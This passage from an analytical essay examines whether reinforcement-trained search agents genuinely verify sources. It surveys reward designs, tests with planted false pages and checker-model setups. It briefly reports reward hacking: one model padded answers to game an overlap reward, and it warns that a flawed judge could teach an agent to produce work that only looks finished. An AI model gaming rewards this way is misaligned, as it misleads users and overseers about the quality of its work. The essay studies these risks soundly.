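Jin and colleagues report that Search-R1 verifies its own conclusions, although they never rewarded it for doing so. Their example is a question about the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious. The agent finds that the singer is Britney Spears and that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, then searches for "McComb, Mississippi location". They interpret the last search as self-verification. But an article about the town would look the same if Spears had been born somewhere else, so the search couldn't have exposed an error about her birthplace. The agent's reasoning doesn't express any doubt about the birthplace either. It sets out to find the city and state, which the name "McComb, Mississippi" already gives.

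A better example is *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 questions using live web search, rewarding answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer. In one run, the trained agent found the right answer with its first tool call and then went on to verify it, though its instructions didn't ask it to. The instructions did ask it to think about a research plan, so the planning that the paper also calls emergent was partly prompted.

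Zheng and colleagues present four selected cases as evidence, each showing a different behaviour. They don't count how often the agent cross-checks or compare it with the same model before training. That earlier model had presumably read plenty of human text about double-checking, so it may already have cross-checked. Tool calls and response length increased during training, but longer runs needn't contain more checks. In the SeekBench comparison described earlier, this agent answered without good evidence less often than the base model, which shows that it better judged when to stop searching, but not that it cross-checked more. To establish that checking arose in training, researchers would have to count checks before and after training, then alter the second source and see whether the answer changed.

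In studies of coding agents, some measures of searching and checking fell during training and others rose. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the number of tests that agents ran per attempt fell by 44% to 57% between the first and second pass through the training data. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the cause is unknown. By contrast, the agents in *CodeMidas* (2026) ran a wider variety of verification commands late in training, and their searches and file readings before the first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained the same model with the same pipeline on two different sets of tasks. One version learned to explore more, and the other to finish quickly. In one comparison, a task that had taken 113 turns took 12 after training. The tasks, as well as the reward, therefore seem to determine whether an agent learns to check.

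### Rewarding the steps

Developers can also reward parts of the process. *PiCA* (2026) rewards a step for how much it raises the estimated chance of success. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to reward intermediate retrieval under matched conditions. Adding these rewards improved overall performance, and the results depended on both what was rewarded and which step got the credit. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) scores an agent's reasoning for completeness, factual grounding and connections between pieces of evidence, and reports that the resulting agents also do well on open-ended research tasks. *ReSeek* (2025) adds a separate action that lets the agent judge its own progress and correct course during a run.

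A model can learn to maximize any such reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *MaskSearch* (2025) tried rewarding answers for how much of the correct text they contained, and the model padded its answers with irrelevant material. Rewarding checks carries a similar risk. *LocalAgent* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to call a verification tool, warns that adding the rewards together would let the model earn credit for using the tool while its answers were wrong. It labels training examples by whether the model succeeds without the tool or only with it, so that training can reward the decision to use the tool as well as the use itself. This comes close to meeting the condition that checks should depend on the risk of error.

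Yang and colleagues trained agents specifically to resist false documents. In the lighthouse example, the agent would get the same question with several versions of the document collection. In one version, eight short pages falsely give the tower's height as 42 metres. In another, eight pages with the same wording correctly give 24. The list of lights gives the correct height in both. In a third version, the researchers change the list itself to 42, which makes 42 the right answer. In the last, they delete the evidence, so the agent should abstain. Since the true and false pages differ only in the answer, the agent can't learn to recognise falsehoods by their style.

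Training has two stages. In the first, a larger model produces demonstrations with the help of a hidden note naming the articles that lead to the evidence. The researchers keep the good runs, remove the note and train the smaller model to imitate those runs. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a right answer if it found the evidence and 0.25 if it didn't. It receives 1 for abstaining when the evidence is missing, 0 for abstaining otherwise, and −0.1 for any other response. It also gets a bonus for reaching the evidence, whatever it answers.

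| Qwen2.5-7B | Deference, eight echoes | Found the evidence, eight echoes | Correct, eight echoes | Abstained, evidence deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Trained on exact matches | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Trained by Yang and colleagues | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The agent deferred half as often but was still right only about one time in six. It also declined 27.8% of questions when the evidence was intact, so it did not abstain very selectively.

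The demonstrations mattered most. Reinforcement learning without them left deference at 69.4%, apparently because the model so rarely searched past the echoes that there was little good behaviour to reward. Deference was 47.2% with the demonstrations but no reinforcement learning. The bonus for finding evidence made almost no difference in the full system, but it helped when the smaller model had to produce its own demonstrations.

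The improvement carried over to two search methods that the agent had not trained with, where deference was 29.4% and 25.1%. The false pages were still short, unsupported claims, so this doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to new kinds of falsehood, such as the long article with an invented study that misled GPT-5 in the invented webs. The version with the altered list rewards the agent for believing whatever the primary source gives, so this training encourages agents to look for a primary source but not to doubt one.

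Training an agent to be cautious in one way may not make it cautious in others either. Yang and colleagues also tested AWA-RL, an agent whose developers rewarded it for abstaining when appropriate. Under its own prompt, it never abstained when the evidence was missing, and it deferred to eight echoes 58.6% of the time. *MetaResearcher* (2026) proposes a training environment that changes over time and includes adversarial information, which would at least expose agents to more kinds of error.

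### Can a trained habit be a reason?

Suppose reinforcement learning produces an agent that reliably checks a hobbyist's figure against the list of lights. A sceptic might object that the agent does this because checking earned rewards, not because the figure could be wrong.

The objection confuses the origin of a habit with what triggers it. An apprentice surveyor may repeat odd measurements because her teacher scolded her for not doing so. The scolding explains her habit, but she measures this particular wall again because the reading was odd. Likewise, a trained agent needs no further reward to keep checking, so something it has read must trigger each check. On Butlin's account, the training even counts in the agent's favour.

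What training rewards can affect when an agent checks sources and how it uses what it finds. An agent that learned to compare sources because doing so led to right answers might take the same steps on the lighthouse question as one that got a bonus for opening a second page. But if the user supplied a certified survey, the first agent should skip the check, while the second would still open another page. The second agent would also have no particular incentive to change its answer if the second page contradicted the first.

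The surveyor can still understand why repeating a measurement helps and endorse the practice, which the agent perhaps can't do. For philosophers who think acting for a reason requires this, reward alone won't be enough. The fourth condition for verification is weaker and requires only that checks depend on the risk of error. Even that is hard to establish, because an agent trained against echoes may be responding to short claims that appear several times, a pattern that accompanies error in its training collection but may not elsewhere. Testing the agent on new kinds of falsehood would therefore also help show what its reason for checking is, in this weaker sense.

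### Protocols and second models

A magazine's fact-checker may confirm every name and number because the house rules require it, without doubting any of them. Her checking still has a purpose, because the people who wrote the rules knew that some would be wrong. A trained fact-checking model can be in the same position. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which assesses misinformation in text and images, learns first from demonstrations and then from rewards. One reward measures how much the evidence it cites overlaps with a reference set, dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. If it cites three items, two of which make up the whole reference set, it gets 2/3, but only if it also identifies the source of the problem correctly. The model is given a claim to test from the start, so it never has to notice that something is doubtful.

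How well a verification protocol works depends on the evidence it requires. In *Harness-1* (2026), a search agent can't give a document the top importance rating without prior verification. The verification tool compares a claim with documents the agent has already collected. It could therefore mark 42 metres as verified based on two copies of the hobbyist's page, unless another document in the collection contradicted it.

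A second model can take over the testing. In *FALCA* (2026), a Searcher proposes candidate answers and a Falsifier challenges them before they enter the research record. The system removes rejected candidates and turns unresolved points into new search targets. If the Searcher proposes 42 metres and the Falsifier finds the list of lights, the system drops the figure. The Searcher didn't test its own claim, and the Falsifier needed a claim to test and couldn't have changed the answer by itself. Together with the rule that connects them, they can meet all four conditions, so a pair can verify something that neither part would verify alone.

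The pair loses this advantage if the Searcher can ignore the result of the check, or if both models depend on the same bad evidence. Suppose that a searcher accepts 60% of false claims and a checker misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 18% of false claims get through. That rises to 48% if the checker reads the same search results and so misses 80% of the false claims the searcher accepted. The checking agent in the MisKnow-Agent experiments had this problem because it searched a collection that still contained the planted documents.

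Models that check other models also make mistakes. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge that decides whether another agent has completed a task on a computer and can probe the result. After training, the judge agreed 81.4% of the time with a program that tested the outcome, compared with 77.8% for a version that only had instructions. The trained judge probed slightly less often, but far fewer of its probes failed to run. Its verdicts served as the other agent's reward, so its remaining errors could teach that agent to produce work that only looks finished.

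Anyone who can modify such a system can replace its second model with one that approves everything, to test whether the original does any checking. If the answers stay the same even when the sources contain errors, the original was not really checking them.
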